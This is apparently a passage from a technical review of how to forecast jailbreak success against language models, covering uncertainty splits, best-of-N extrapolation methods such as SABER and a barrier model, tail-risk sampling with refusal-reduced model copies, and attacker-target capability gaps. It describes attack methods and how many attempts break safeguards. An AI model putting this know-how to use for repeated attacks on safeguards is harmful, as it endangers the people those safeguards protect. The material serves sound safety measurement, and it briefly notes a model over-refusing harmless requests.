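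More evidence reduces the epistemic part on average, but a particular result can increase it, as Ergun and colleagues note. Suppose a forecaster starts from a flat curve and sees an attack fail ten times out of ten. The forecast is now 8% and the epistemic variance is 0.0059. If the eleventh attempt succeeds, the forecaster learns that the earlier confidence was partly misplaced, and the forecast rises to 15% and the epistemic variance to 0.0093.

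The starting curve strongly affects the forecast in small tests, especially when the attack rarely works. After four failures in four attempts, a flat starting curve gives a forecast of 17%. A starting curve with an average of 5% and the same weight of two attempts gives 1.7%. Both forecasts are correct given their starting curves, so a forecaster with so little data should state which curve they used.

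The formula also assumes that every attempt shares one θ. Ergun and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't fully account for differences between items, dependence between outcomes or uncertainty about the starting curve. A forecaster who has pooled attempts from different cases should therefore first separate variation between cases from variation within them.

### The same split in bits

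Machine-learning papers more often measure uncertainty with entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is measured in bits, and runs from zero when the outcome is certain to 1 bit when p is 0.5. It splits in much the same way as the variance:

H(E[θ]) = E[H(θ)] + I(Y; θ)

The aleatoric part is the expected entropy, E[H(θ)]. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the outcome and θ, I(Y; θ), which is how much learning θ would reduce the outcome's entropy on average.

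If the belief about θ is flat from 0 to 1, the average θ is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The average of −θ log₂ θ is 1/(4 ln 2), or about 0.36 bits, and the matching term for failure has the same average. The expected entropy is therefore about 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information.

All five beliefs in the next table give a 50% probability of success, so each has a total uncertainty of 0.25 measured as variance, or 1 bit measured as entropy.

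| Belief about θ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat start, then 200 successes in 400 | 0.2494 | 0.0006 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Flat start, then 2 successes in 4 | 0.2143 | 0.0357 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Flat | 0.1667 | 0.0833 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

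The two measures rank these beliefs in the same order because they are derived in the same way. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) derives both from a forecaster's expected penalty for errors. The total is the expected penalty for the best forecast available now, the aleatoric part is the expected penalty if the forecaster learned θ before forecasting, and the epistemic part is the difference. Using squared error as the penalty gives the variance split, and using the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome gives the entropy split.

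### Whether the epistemic part measures ignorance

A forecaster with a flat belief knows only that θ is a probability, yet the entropy split classes just 28% of the uncertainty as epistemic. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) consider this a serious defect because, in their view, a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be largest under complete ignorance, which they represent by the flat belief. Mutual information is instead largest when the forecaster knows that θ is either zero or one but not which. They argue that this forecaster knows more than nothing, having ruled out every value in between. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the remaining possibilities rather than ignorance.

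Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information changes when a belief moves along the scale without changing width. It is 0.039 bits for a flat belief between 30% and 70%, but 0.068 bits for one between 60% and 100%, though both cover 40 points. The objection is correct in principle, but their own example, a move to between 45% and 85%, has a smaller effect than they report. They give 0.08 bits for the new position, while direct calculation gives 0.043.

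Their claim that spreading a belief out can fail to increase mutual information is wrong. The property they test requires the belief's average to stay fixed, but their example moves it from 0.70 to 0.50. Sale and colleagues later proved that mutual information always rises when a belief spreads out around the same average.

In the same 2024 paper, they proposed the variance split as a remedy. It solves the problem of location, because a flat belief 40 points wide has a variance of 0.0133 wherever it sits. It doesn't solve the problem of complete ignorance, because a flat belief from zero to one has an epistemic variance of 0.0833, only a third of the total, and the largest possible value of 0.25 again belongs to the belief that θ is either zero or one. The paper's theorem claims the maximum under ignorance only for total uncertainty. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic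 Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, therefore wrongly cite the split as avoiding all of the violations.

No split whose two parts add up to the total can meet this demand. A flat belief and an all-or-nothing belief both give a forecast of 50%, so they have the same total uncertainty. Under the flat belief, θ could well lie between 0 and 1, so part of the total must be aleatoric. Under the all-or-nothing belief, θ is either 0 or 1, so none of the total is aleatoric and the epistemic part is larger.

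It's doubtful that this is a defect. Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, reject Wimmer and colleagues' requirement, although the two papers share authors. They argue that when all the uncertainty is epistemic, it should be greatest for the all-or-nothing belief, in which θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. They propose measuring each kind of uncertainty by the distance from a belief to the nearest belief without that kind. If distance is measured along the θ scale, the epistemic part is 0.25 for a flat belief and 0.5 for an all-or-nothing belief, so this measure keeps the order that Wimmer and colleagues object to.

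That order is the useful one for attack forecasts because a single attempt reduces the epistemic variance of an all-or-nothing belief from 0.25 to zero, but that of a flat belief only from 0.083 to 0.056. A tester with one attempt left should use it on the all-or-nothing case.

Wimmer and colleagues make another, more important criticism that applies equally to variance. The aleatoric part is only an estimate, and it depends on what the forecaster knows. It rises from 0.167 for the flat belief to 0.214 after two successes in four attempts and 0.249 after 200 in 400, though the target hasn't changed. With a flat belief, the true within-case variance could be anything from zero to 0.25. A forecaster who has run only a few attempts shouldn't describe the aleatoric part as a known amount of randomness that no test could remove.

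Wimmer and colleagues saw a related problem in image classifiers. As they added training data, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell in three of four comparisons, when it should have risen toward its true value. *Position* describes an even worse case, in which the epistemic and aleatoric estimates from an ensemble (a group of separately trained neural networks) were almost perfectly correlated, so they measured practically the same thing. These results are a good reason to distrust a split based on how much several networks disagree, but they are less worrying for a split based on repeated attempts, which show directly how often the same case gives different results.

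### What to report for a yes-or-no outcome

Variance is the better measure for attack success, mainly because testers can estimate both of its parts from two attempts per case. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that such pairs are enough for the variance split, as part of a theory of when these estimates match reality (higher-order calibration). Pairs don't determine the entropy split. For example, in one population 30% of cases never succeed, 30% always succeed and 40% have a success probability of 0.5. In another, half the cases have θ = 0.113 and half have θ = 0.887. Both produce the same pair frequencies as the mixed population, with a variance of 0.15 between cases. But the mutual information is 0.60 bits in the first and 0.49 in the second, and a tester with only pairs couldn't tell which value is right.

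Using variance is also becoming common in research on binary outcomes. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, defines epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the predicted probability instead of using the entropy version. Grünefeld and colleagues also use the variance split throughout their paper, and their mistake about complete ignorance doesn't affect the formula.

A variance is hard to interpret by itself, though, and it can mislead when success is rare. Suppose an attack has failed 98 times in a row. Starting from a flat curve, the forecast is 1% and the epistemic variance is about 0.0001, smaller than the 0.0006 after 200 successes in 400 attempts. But the standard deviation of θ, the square root of the variance, is about 1 percentage point, as large as the forecast. After 200 successes in 400 attempts, it is 2.5 points on a forecast of 50%. For the attack that failed 98 times,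 the epistemic share of the total is only 1% when measured by variance but about 7.5% when measured by entropy, so the epistemic uncertainty is easier to notice with entropy here.

The range of plausible values for θ is a clearer warning than either measure. For the attack that failed 98 times, the forecaster should be 95% confident that θ is below 3%, which is three times the forecast. A report on a single case should therefore give the predicted probability, a range for θ, the epistemic variance, the starting curve and the number of attempts. For a set of cases, it should give the average success rate with its standard error, the variance between and within cases, the number of cases, and the number of attempts at each.

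## Forecasting many attempts from a few

An attacker with a script can try a case thousands of times, but few testers can run that many attempts on every case. Testers instead run each case perhaps 100 times and forecast ASR@1,000 from the results. The forecast depends mostly on the hardest cases, including those where no test attempt succeeded.

### How a low success rate grows

As the comparison with 392 attempts showed, an attacker who tries often enough will almost certainly succeed at least once, even on a case with a θ of 1%. The probability that N independent attempts on a case all fail is (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this probability over a set of cases gives the share with no successful attempt, and ASR@N is one minus that average.

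The average depends on how θ is spread across the cases. In each of these invented populations, about 9% of single attempts succeed.

| Population | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case has θ = 9% | 9% | 61% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| θ follows a Beta curve with parameters 0.4 and 4 | 9% | 41% | 74% | 89% |
| 9% of cases always succeed, the rest never do | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

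In the middle population, about 12% of cases have a θ below one in 1,000. Attacks succeed on the easy cases within the first few attempts, and after that the growth in ASR depends on how many hard cases there are and how hard they are. A tester who knows only the single-attempt rate can't tell whether ASR@1,000 will be 9% or 100%.

No forecast is necessary if the tester has already made at least N attempts per case. Suppose k of a case's M recorded attempts succeeded. The chance that N of them, picked at random, include a success is

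1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts from M. Case B succeeded twice in five attempts, so its chance of at least one success in two attempts is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this formula but warns that it describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts are genuinely different. If neither the attack nor the target varies, 100 attempts are just one attempt copied 100 times. The paper recommends counting the distinct responses to each case and dividing by the number of attempts, which gave 0.97 to 1.00 in its main experiments. A low figure is a clear warning, but a high one proves little, because a target can word the same refusal in 100 ways.

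Judge errors also accumulate over many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a judge wrongly marks a fraction f of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, a case that can never succeed will still appear to succeed at least once in K attempts with probability 1 − (1 − f)^K. With an error rate of one in 1,000, this probability is 63% after 1,000 attempts, so a judge that is good enough for measuring ASR@1 can be useless for measuring ASR@1,000.

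Some attacks use each failure to refine the next attempt, so a formula that assumes independent attempts may not apply to them. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested one in which a second model refines the prompt step by step. Against Fable 5, 247 of the attack's 477 successes came at the first step. The later steps may have been just as effective, since early steps succeed on the easier cases and leave the harder ones for later.

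### How SABER makes its forecast

Feng, Liu and colleagues introduced the forecasting method SABER in January 2026 in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. SABER assumes that θ varies across cases according to a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that all attempts at a case are independent and share the same θ.

The tester runs each case n times and counts the successes. Under the Beta assumption, the probability of k successes in n attempts is

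P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the Beta function, the constant that makes the area under a Beta curve equal to one. SABER picks the α and β that make the counts from all the cases together most probable. A simpler method would be to calculate each case's success rate and draw a Beta curve through the rates, but that treats a case with no successes in 100 attempts as if its θ were exactly zero. Fitting the counts allows for the possibility that θ is small and the case was lucky to survive.

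Averaging (1 − θ)^N over a Beta curve gives an exact formula for the share of cases that survive N attempts:

share surviving = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. When N is large, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), which gives SABER's law:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)

A relationship in which a quantity changes with a fixed power of N is called a power law. Here, every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of survivors by 10^(−α), which is about 0.4 when α is 0.4, so the share falls faster when α is larger. Feng and colleagues state the reverse in one passage, but their formula clearly gives this result. The approximation is poor for small N. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, it gives an ASR@10 of 33% instead of 41%. Replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2 corrects nearly all of this error.

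The version that worked best in most of their tests starts from the measured ASR@n and uses the law only to extend it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The anchored estimator extrapolates from a measured survival rate. If 26% of cases have survived 100 attempts and α is 0.4, then 26% × 0.1^0.4, or about 10%, should survive 1,000. The estimator doesn't need β, and starting from a measured rate reduces the error somewhat if the true distribution of θ isn't quite a Beta distribution.

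### How well SABER predicted 1,000 attempts

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They used three attacks, two targets (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, for 12 combinations. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1,000. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request, forecast ASR@1,000 from them, and repeated this five times.

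SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The baseline, which put each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − θ)^N as θ, was off by 12.04 points. The baseline wrongly treats every request with no observed successes as unbreakable. If each attempt on a request has a 0.3% chance of success, there is a 74% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, and the baseline would then forecast that no attempt will ever succeed. But 1,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

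This table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini with HarmBench's own judge. The single-attempt rates follow from the fitted curves.

| Attack | Fitted α | Single-attempt rate | True ASR@1,000 | SABER | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned string added to the request | 0.16 | 27% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Random changes to letters | 0.37 | 15% | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Rewriting by a trained model | 0.99 | 20% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 97.5% |

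The learned string is the most successful attack on a single attempt but the least successful over 1,000. Random letter changes overtake it by the 15th attempt. A company that compared these attacks using ASR@1 would misjudge which is most dangerous when attackers can try many times.

SABER needs a fair number of requests to work well. When Feng and colleagues fitted it to all 159 requests, the average error was 1.7 points, but it rose to 2.1 with 80 requests and 2.9 with 40. They also simulated different ways to divide 10,000 attempts among cases, with α = 0.4 and β = 4. The estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 cases. Two attempts per case are enough to estimate an average success rate, but they provide little information about how hard the hardest cases are.

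Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. The worst was 82.5%, against a true rate of 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SABER tends to underestimate, which is the more dangerous error for a safety forecast, and leave the cause for later work.

### Heterogeneity and ignorance in the same forecast

Suppose a tester fits SABER and gets α = 0.4 and β = 4, as in the middle row of the first table. The single-attempt success rate is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69 and 1,000^(−0.4) is about 0.063. Their product is about 0.11, so about 11% of cases should remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, and ASR@1,000 is about 89%.

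The tester doesn't know α exactly. If α could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, with β still at 4, the forecast ranges from about 81% to 94%. That much uncertainty about α is realistic. By SABER's variance formula, a test with 159 cases leaves a standard error of about 0.04 on α even with unlimited attempts per case, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.47.

The Beta curve describes heterogeneity among cases. Attacks succeed at once on some cases and fail 1,000 times on others, and this difference would remain even if the tester knew α and β exactly. The range from 81% to 94% is epistemic, because it comes from not knowing which Beta curve is right, and testing more cases would narrow it. In a forecast for 159 new cases, chance variation in which cases are drawn adds a standard error of about 2.5 points.

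Anchoring makes good use of the tester's existing measurements. If the measured ASR@100 is 74%, the same range of α gives an ASR@1,000 between 87% and 92%. SABER computes its confidence interval by putting a low and a high value of α into the anchored formula. This treats the measured ASR@100 as exact, so the interval is slightly too narrow even if everything else is right.

Feng and colleagues also use SABER to forecast how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given ASR, and a modest uncertainty about α makes this forecast very uncertain. In this example, reaching 95% takes about 79,000 attempts if α is 0.3, about 6,600 if it is 0.4, and about 1,500 if it is 0.5. A developer setting a limit on attempts would be unwise to rely on the middle figure.

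### A rival curve

Under SABER's law, each tenfold increase in attempts removes the same fraction of the surviving cases. Hughes and colleagues had seen roughly this pattern in 2024, when they introduced the attack that randomly changes letters. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) disputes the law.

Biroli's model borrows from physics, where a particle needs a lucky burst of energy to cross a barrier. It separates two kinds of variation that SABER combines: an attacker can alter the wording of a request, and the target can respond differently to the same wording. The probability that one response is harmful is

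p = e^(−a − h/T)

where a is a barrier that belongs to the request, h is an extra barrier that depends on the wording, and T is the temperature. (If the formula gives more than 1, p is 1.) Five numbers describe a target under a given attack: the average and spread of a, the average and spread of a second quantity that determines how large h tends to be for each request, and the correlation between the two.

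The separation matters because all responses to one wording depend on how well that wording works. Suppose half the wordings of a request give a 20% chance of success per response and the other half give none. An attacker who tries ten random wordings once each has a 65% chance of at least one success. An attacker who picks one random wording and asks for ten responses has only a 45% chance, because that wording may never work.

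If the attacker takes only one response per wording, the differences between wordings average out within each request, and θ is that average. The only disagreement with SABER is then about how θ varies across requests. Biroli finds that the effective barrier, −ln θ, follows a bell curve across requests. The barrier is 4.6 when θ is 1% and 6.9 when θ is 0.1%. A bell curve of barriers implies fewer requests with an extremely small θ than a Beta curve does, so fewer requests can withstand a very long attack.

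The exponent that SABER treats as fixed therefore keeps rising as N grows, although under SABER's law it should level off. On Alibaba's 2024 open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli measured an exponent of 0.33 at 30 attempts, 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000.

Biroli tested the forecasts on 400 harmful requests and two Qwen2.5 models. The attack added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, and each noisy version counted as a new wording. Biroli fitted the barrier model to 100 versions of each request, with 300 responses to each version, and then ran a separate attack with 10,000 versions and one response each. For comparison, Biroli also fitted SABER's Beta curve to the same 100 versions.

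Beyond 100 attempts, the barrier model's forecast of the share of surviving requests was off by a factor of about 1.2 on both targets. The Beta curve was off by a factor of 1.6 on the smaller target and 1.9 on the larger. The barrier model also did better than the Beta curve when Biroli used a stricter judge, which matters because a human audit found that the main judge was often wrong. Under the stricter labels, it also did better when fitted to half of the requests and tested on the other half.

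The gap between the two forecasts can look larger than it is. On the smaller target, they were equally good up to about 300 attempts, by which point both would have put the ASR above 99.9%. On a second set of 200 requests, the barrier model was again better under the main judge, but the two methods performed almost equally well under the stricter labels.

Biroli also keeps requests that never succeeded, treating them as censored observations whose barriers are above some level but have no assigned value. Dropping them made Llama 3.1 8B look much weaker, raising the θ of a typical request from about 6% to 13%.

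Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan had reported earlier in 2026 that the power law eventually gives way to a much faster, exponential decline in survivors. Biroli found the same decline but attributes it to the size of the test set. In a set of 400 requests, the curve follows the single hardest request once attacks have almost certainly succeeded on the others. When Biroli drew larger sets, the change came later, as this explanation predicts. A tester who extrapolated the final, steep part of such a curve to a larger population would greatly overestimate how quickly attacks would succeed on its hardest requests.

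### When the curve itself may be wrong

The choice between a fixed and a drifting exponent is an example of model-form uncertainty. Suppose 26% of cases have survived 100 attempts. With a fixed exponent of 0.4, about 10% survive 1,000 attempts and 4% survive 10,000. If the exponent averages 0.5 over the first tenfold increase and 0.7 over the next, the figures are about 8% and 2%. The forecasts are close at 1,000 attempts, but they differ by more than a factor of two at 10,000, where the tester can't check them.

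SABER's confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty because it assumes a Beta curve and reflects only uncertainty about which Beta curve fits best. A larger test can therefore narrow the interval without making the forecast more accurate. With 10,000 cases, the interval for the share surviving 10,000 attempts would be about 4.0% to 4.4%. If the exponent drifts as in the example, the true share is outside that interval.

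Feng and colleagues checked whether their counts fit a Beta curve, and in nine of their 12 combinations the two were compatible. In the other three, the misfit was borderline or came from too many requests with a success rate near zero or one. But a forecast for 10,000 attempts depends on requests whose θ is too small to measure in 100, so this check can't cover them.

Both models also assume that every case falls eventually. A hard-coded filter might make some cases impossible, and Feng and colleagues describe a version of SABER in which a share π of cases has a θ of exactly zero:

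ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α))

If 5% of cases are impossible, ASR@N can never exceed 95%, whereas under the original law it eventually reaches 100%. A short test can't distinguish an impossible case from one with a θ of one in a million.

The barrier model deserves more weight for attacks that make small random changes, since it has passed a test at 10,000 attempts. Biroli excludes attacks that refine their prompts step by step and didn't test rewriting by another model, but SABER handled such rewriting well up to 1,000 attempts. Neither paper tested a frontier model from 2026. A forecaster should therefore fit both curves and report both forecasts, treating the gap between them as a minimum for the model-form uncertainty. The forecaster can also test each curve by fitting it to the first 20 attempts and forecasting ASR@100, because a curve that fails over that range is unlikely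 to do better over a longer one.

### The most dangerous request among many

SABER's forecasts depend on the hardest cases. For a company with millions of users, the easiest cases matter more, because it receives a huge number of different requests, most only once, and a few may have an unusually high θ. A test with 1,000 requests will probably miss a kind that turns up once in 100,000.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small sample of requests to forecast the highest θ among many. They estimated θ for each test request, including those that had never visibly succeeded, and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln θ). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line once the score is high enough. They fitted this line to the ten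 highest scores and extended it to higher ones.

Suppose one request in 100 has a θ of at least 10^(−8), and one in 1,000 has a θ of at least 10^(−5). A straight line means the exponent is multiplied by the same factor, here 5/8, with every tenfold increase in requests. The highest θ should then be about 10^(−3.1), or one in 1,300, among 10,000 requests, and about one in 90 among 100,000. The forecast is very sensitive to the measurements. If the second value were 10^(−6), the forecast for 100,000 requests would be one in 2,400.

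Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests per substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest θ among 10,000 to 90,000. They then compared the forecasts with the actual values for four Claude models from 2024. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a tester can calculate without generating any responses.

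The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the top ten. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the alternative, so they tended to err on the cautious side by overestimating the risk.

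A smaller experiment came closer to a real attack. The researchers sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, but the experiment covered only 10,000 requests and excluded substances for which the model was already easy to break.

The method assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests and that attackers won't adapt to the target. Neither assumption is safe once people start sharing what works. Jones and colleagues also leave uncertainty estimates to later work, so their forecasts lack the range that a line fitted to ten points clearly needs.

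### Measuring very small probabilities

Extreme-value forecasts need an estimate of θ for individual requests, and ordinary sampling is slow when θ is tiny. A request with a θ of one in 10,000 needs about 10,000 attempts to produce one success. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) describes a shortcut that uses a less safe copy of the target.

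They alter the target's internal activity so that it refuses less often, sample responses from the altered copy, and correct for the change. Each harmful response counts in proportion to how likely the original target was to write it:

estimated θ = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the target / probability under the copy]

Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in 10,000 under the target and one in ten under the copy. In 500 samples, the copy will produce it about 50 times, and each one counts as 0.001 of a success. The estimate is therefore 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. The target would probably have produced no harmful responses in the same number of samples. This technique is called importance sampling.

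Angell and colleagues applied the method to 313 undisguised harmful requests and five small open models. They checked it against 10,000 ordinary responses per request and found that it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. The check left out requests with no successes in the 10,000 responses, so the method's estimates for those requests, some below one in a billion, have not been directly confirmed.

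Ordinary samples are informative on their own. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely response, 1.6% of the requests succeeded. After 10,000 random responses, 74% had succeeded at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, a model from 2025, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Rewording had an even larger effect. Another model paraphrased each request 25 times, with no attempt to make the requests more effective. For one request, the most successful paraphrase raised the estimated θ on Llama 3.1 8B from about one in eight million to 28%. A precise estimate of θ for one wording can therefore be far from the θ of another wording of the same request.

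They also used the estimates to forecast the highest θ among new requests. If a share F of test requests has a θ below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − F^n. The forecasts matched the results well, but the test was fairly easy because the researchers split the paraphrases at random, so many of the "new" requests reworded ones they had already measured.

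The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model. It also relies on a judge. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering.

### What zero successes show

After n failures in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that θ is below about 3/n, which gives the earlier limit of 3% after 98 failures. If θ is 3%, an attacker is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the tester would need about 58,000 failures in a row.

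After 100 failures, the starting belief still strongly affects the forecast. These three forecasters have seen the same case fail 100 times, and each estimates the chance that it succeeds at least once in the next 1,000 attempts.

| Belief before the test | Chance of a success in the next 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible | 91% |
| θ follows the Beta curve with α = 0.4 and β = 4 | 61% |
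| 20% of cases are impossible, and the rest follow that Beta curve | 31% |

The test can't settle which of them is right. Results from similar cases can help, because they show how often a later attempt succeeds after the first 100 fail.

Spreading the attempts over many cases bounds the average θ but reveals very little about ASR@1,000. If the tester makes one attempt on each of 300 randomly chosen cases and all of them fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the average θ is below about 1%. But if every case had a θ of 0.5%, all 300 attempts would still fail 22% of the time, and an attacker with 1,000 attempts per case would break more than 99% of the cases. Running each of the 300 cases 100 times would reveal far more about weak cases like these, but it would still miss a rare kind of easy case that the tester had failed to include.

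A tester learns more from zero successes when they can see how close the attempts came to succeeding. Two requests may each yield no successes in 100 attempts, even though θ is one in 1,000 for one and one in a billion for the other. Importance sampling can tell them apart. Angell and colleagues found many more requests with a non-zero θ using 500 samples from the altered copies than using 1,000 ordinary samples.

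Knowing why the attempts failed can improve the forecast. If a filter blocked the prompt and always makes the same decision on the same text, every repeat of that prompt will fail too, so one failure is enough to forecast the rest. That forecast doesn't extend to other wordings.

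## Forecasting models and attackers not yet tested

When nobody has attacked a target yet, most of the uncertainty in a forecast is about how closely the target resembles those that testers have attacked.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, measured how much targets that share a model can differ. They gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 100 different sets of standing instructions and sent each version the same 2,622 attack prompts. The ASR ranged from 22% to 80%. With that many prompts, chance moves a measured rate by only about one percentage point, so nearly all of the spread comes from real differences between the versions.

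For someone forecasting version 101, this spread is epistemic uncertainty, as it was for prompt 17. They could reduce it by making a few attempts on version 101 or by learning something about that version that correlates with vulnerability.

### The capability-gap curve

One such fact is how capable the target is compared with the attacker. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had 22 open models write attack prompts for 29 target models, for more than 600 pairs in all. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers wouldn't refuse. They used 50 HarmBench requests, allowed up to 25 attempts per request, and kept the result of whichever of four attack methods did best against each target. The result is therefore roughly an ASR@25 for an attacker who already knows which of the four methods works best.

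They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and converted the scores to log-odds. The log-odds of a proportion p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For example, an attacker that scores 62% has a gap of about −1 against a target that scores 82%.

For each target, they fitted a straight line:

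log-odds of ASR = k × gap + b

On a percentage scale, this line becomes an S-shaped curve. To forecast attacks on future models, Panfilov and colleagues used a median line over the targets, with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. At a gap of zero, the log-odds are −0.79, which is an ASR of about 31%. At a gap of −1, they are −2.52, or about 7%.

These figures are probably too low. The appendix lists fitted lines for 27 targets, and the researchers left four out of the median because the lines fitted badly. Only one of the other 23 has an intercept below −0.79, so −0.79 can't be their median. Their median is 1.23, which would put the ASR at 77% when attacker and target are equally capable. The appendix fits seem to use fewer attacks than the main results, but that should lower the success rates, so it wouldn't explain the higher median.

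One possible explanation is that −0.79 is the gap at which the ASR reaches 50%, rather than the intercept. The 23 lines cross 50% at a median gap of −0.74, which is close. The two readings give very different forecasts:

| Gap | ASR if −0.79 is the intercept | ASR if −0.79 is the 50% point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 96% |
| 0 | 31% | 80% |
| −1 | 7% | 41% |
| −2 | 1% | 11% |

Anyone using the curve should start from the lines for individual targets instead of the median line.

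The four targets that the researchers left out are the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B. All were much harder to attack than their exam scores would suggest. Llama 2 7B's line gives an ASR of 1.6% at equal capability, compared with 95% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Llama 2's safety training made it refuse too many requests, including harmless ones, and that Meta trained Llama 3 8B on examples of attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

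An exam score doesn't directly measure how hard a developer worked on safety. A forecaster who drops the outliers assumes that the next developer won't make an unusual effort, and a developer forecasting its own model may know that this assumption is wrong.

### What the bands around the curve cover

Panfilov and colleagues drew uncertainty bands with a bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population it came from. For a given target, they repeatedly drew a random sample of the tested attackers, allowing repeats and keeping the original sample size, and refit the line each time. The spread of these lines shows how much the fit depends on which attackers were in the study. The bands also include the scatter of individual attackers around each line.

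A band like this applies to a new attacker and a target that testers have already attacked. It doesn't include uncertainty about the target, the 50 requests, the judge or the four attacks, because these are the same in every resample. The choice of requests clearly matters. When the researchers ran one attack on ClearHarm, a different set of harmful requests, every attacker had a higher success rate than on HarmBench.

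They also averaged the predictions for targets from the same family, so the result includes the differences between family members. The Qwen2.5 family's curve closely matched the results for newer closed models from OpenAI and Google. The Llama 3 curve lay further to the right, so an attacker needed a larger advantage to reach the same success rate. But a forecaster in early 2025 would have had to guess that the closed models would behave like Qwen2.5 rather than Llama 3.

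On average, 5% of the measured success rates fell outside the 95% bands, as they should. But the share was 48% for Llama 2 7B and 22% for Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers had also fitted the lines to those same measurements, so even the 5% average is only weak evidence that the bands would hold for new targets.

The bands also don't include uncertainty about how to define the gap. Panfilov and colleagues tried a definition based on the ratio of the two exam scores, and it fitted the data slightly better than log-odds did. They kept log-odds because they expected it to work better once models scored near the top of the exam.

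This choice strongly affects their best-known forecast, that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. They assumed that a human attacker would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, a target that scores 99% is as far ahead of this human as a model scoring 62% is ahead of one scoring 13%, but by ratio, even a target with a perfect score is only as far ahead as a model scoring 62% is ahead of one scoring 56%. The ratio version would therefore predict a much smaller decline, and the existing data can't show which version is right.

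### Predicting from similar behaviour

Helm and colleagues use a target's responses instead of its exam score. A program turns each response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The method calculates the distance between two targets by comparing their responses to the same prompts, then uses these distances to draw a map with similar targets close together. To forecast a new target's ASR, the tester sends it a few prompts, called probes, uses its responses to place it on the map, and predicts from the ASRs of the targets already there.

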